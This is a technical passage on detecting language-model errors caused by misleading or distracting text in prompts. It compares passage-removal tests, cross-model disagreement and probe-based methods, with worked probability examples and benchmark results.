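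AUROC is better evidence that the distractors add information, because scaling every score by the same amount can't improve it. On four benchmarks, Qwen3's original confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.70, and CaliDist raised this to 0.64 to 0.78. Sampling agreement reached only 0.51 to 0.53. On CommonsenseQA, CaliDist's calibration error was 4.7% for Llama and 1.6% for Qwen, compared with 12.7% and 11.5% for SPUQ.

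These tests started from ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether CaliDist detects errors caused by a distractor already in the prompt. It might, since a model misled by one remark may be easy to sway back. But a model can also be easily swayed from a right answer. On spatial reasoning problems, Nam and colleagues measured the rank correlation between accuracy before and after a user suggested a wrong answer. It was 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.22 for GPT-4.1, which was not statistically significant. For a model like GPT-4.1, a changed answer is weak evidence that the original was wrong.

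### Removing one passage at a time

A more direct test removes the suspect text. When researchers know which text that is, as Akimitsu did, they can simply compare the answers with and without it. A deployed system usually doesn't know which text to suspect, so it has to try each passage in turn:

1. Sample m answers to the full prompt and note the most common one.
2. Remove one passage, keep the instructions unchanged, and sample r answers. Repeat this for each of the n passages.
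3. For each removal, count how many answers still match the original one.
4. Flag any passage whose removal makes most of the answers change, and check its content against a trusted source.

This takes m + n × r model calls. With ten passages and ten answers each time, that is 110 calls, compared with ten for ordinary sampling. Using three answers per removal reduces the total to 40 but makes false alarms common. Suppose no passage matters, the original answer has a probability of 0.90 throughout, and a removal is flagged when fewer than half of its answers match the original. With three answers, each removal has a 2.8% chance of a false alarm, and ten removals have a 25% chance of at least one. With ten answers per removal, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten removals is about 0.1%.

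Examining the removals separately is important because, if one of ten passages is the distractor, nine of the ten shortened prompts still contain it. With the probabilities in the kiwi table, pooling all ten with the full prompt gives a mutual information of only 0.15 nats instead of 0.39. One removal that changes the answer from 185 to 190 is much easier to notice than a modest rise in the pooled score.

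Removing one passage at a time also fails when two passages repeat the same false claim, because the one that remains can still cause the error. Testing the removal of every pair from ten passages would add 45 prompts, or 450 calls with ten answers per prompt.

The most serious false alarms come from passages that the answer needs. Suppose a distractor causes the answer to 50 of 1,000 questions, and 60% of the other 950 answers depend on one useful passage. If the test flags 90% of the distractor cases and all 570 useful-passage cases, it raises 615 alarms, and only 45 of them (7%) involve a distractor.

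The model's answers after a passage is removed can help show whether the passage was useful or a distractor. If it was useful, the answers will often vary, or the model will reply that it doesn't know. Removing a distractor should make the answers agree on a different result, as they do on 190 when the kiwi remark is removed.

This rule fails when a true passage corrects something outdated in the model's memory. In Zhou and colleagues' example about the US president, removing a passage that correctly names a later president would make the model confidently return to its old answer, just as removing the false claim about "Oliver Trump" would. The removal test finds the passage an answer depends on, but someone still has to check whether that passage is true.

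Removing the passage also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining text, which can change an answer by itself. Replacing it with neutral text of the same length reduces this problem.

### Comparing answers from several models

Another option is to keep the prompt and change the model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers both with each other and with those of other models:

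within-model uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − within-model uncertainty.

For the kiwi problem, let the similarity be 1 for equal numbers and 0 otherwise. A model that gives 185 with probability 0.90 and two other answers with probability 0.05 each has a within-model uncertainty of 0.185. If a second model answers as in the clean column of the kiwi table, the total uncertainty is 0.865 and the disagreement is 0.68. If the second model has the same answer distribution as the first, the disagreement is zero.

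The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, math and translation. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones. Resampling the same model rarely reveals these errors, so comparing its answers with those of other models is most useful here.

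Total uncertainty also worked better overall with the same number of samples. Two answers from each of the five models gave an AUROC of 0.746 on the pooled data, compared with 0.707 for ten answers from one model. The average gain was largest on HotpotQA, at 0.15, and small on TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

Weaker models can cause false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and its AUROC there fell from 0.727 to 0.626 when the score included the other models' answers. This result is noisy because each task had only 100 questions, but it makes sense that disagreement from a less accurate model is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

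Tan and colleagues use a second model differently. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe predicts from its hidden state whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines this with the probe on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe,

with λ, unrelated to CaliDist's, chosen on validation data. On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training examples came from the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from the other one. The method needs access to hidden states and labeled answers, which rules out many commercial models.

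Some of the gain probably comes from the second model knowing more. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, a probe on Qwen alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879, and a probe on Llama alone reached 0.874. But adding the small Llama-3.2-3B instead still raised the AUROC to 0.845, so greater knowledge doesn't explain all of the gain.

Tan and colleagues chose this approach because different models rarely shared self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This doesn't prove that the two models' errors are independent, because a larger model that makes few self-consistent errors can't share many of them, and 9.6% could still be well above its usual rate of such errors.

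### Whether two models share an error caused by a distractor

Tan and colleagues measured the 9.6% on questions without added text, where each model's errors came from its own training. A distractor gives both models a shared cause of error. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that disagreement understates uncertainty when the models have similar training data or architectural biases, and a false passage that both models read could have the same effect.

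The same distractors can harm many models. GERB's passages lowered accuracy for 37 of 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 0.2 points. But with an average loss of about 12 points, two models could easily fail on different problems or give different wrong answers to the same one.

*MisleadQA* provides stronger evidence about false passages. Given a false context, the six models Wang and colleagues tested chose the suggested wrong answer 75.4% of the time on average, and each did so at least 61% of the time. If two models each choose that answer on 75.4% of the same questions, they must both choose it on at least 50.8% of them. Each model would therefore share at least two thirds of these errors with the other.

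The comparison with 9.6% is rough. Each model's rate comes from the questions it could answer without context, so the sets differ, and single greedy answers don't measure agreement. The results therefore suggest, but don't directly show, that two models will often repeat the same false passage with high agreement. For the true but irrelevant contexts, five of the six models chose the suggested answer only about 21% of the time. At that rate, two models could have no errors in common, so a second model may still be a useful check on such distractors.

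Models can also share errors because a question has one especially attractive wrong answer. *ADAGE* (2026), a multiple-choice test about proverbs, measured how often models that got an item wrong chose its most popular wrong option. The share was above 50% even in Amharic, where accuracy was close to chance. The paper compares this with 33%, the share if wrong answers were spread evenly. But the most popular option usually gets more than an even share by luck. If ten models choose randomly among three wrong options, the most popular one gets 49% of the choices on average, so the Amharic result alone is weak evidence of a shared cause.

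Changing the model and the context together avoids much of the problem. If the second model is given the kiwi problem without the remark, the remark can't lead it to 185, so a disagreement between the two models is informative again. With retrieved passages, the second model would need a different source for the same fact, because without any passage it may be unable to answer.
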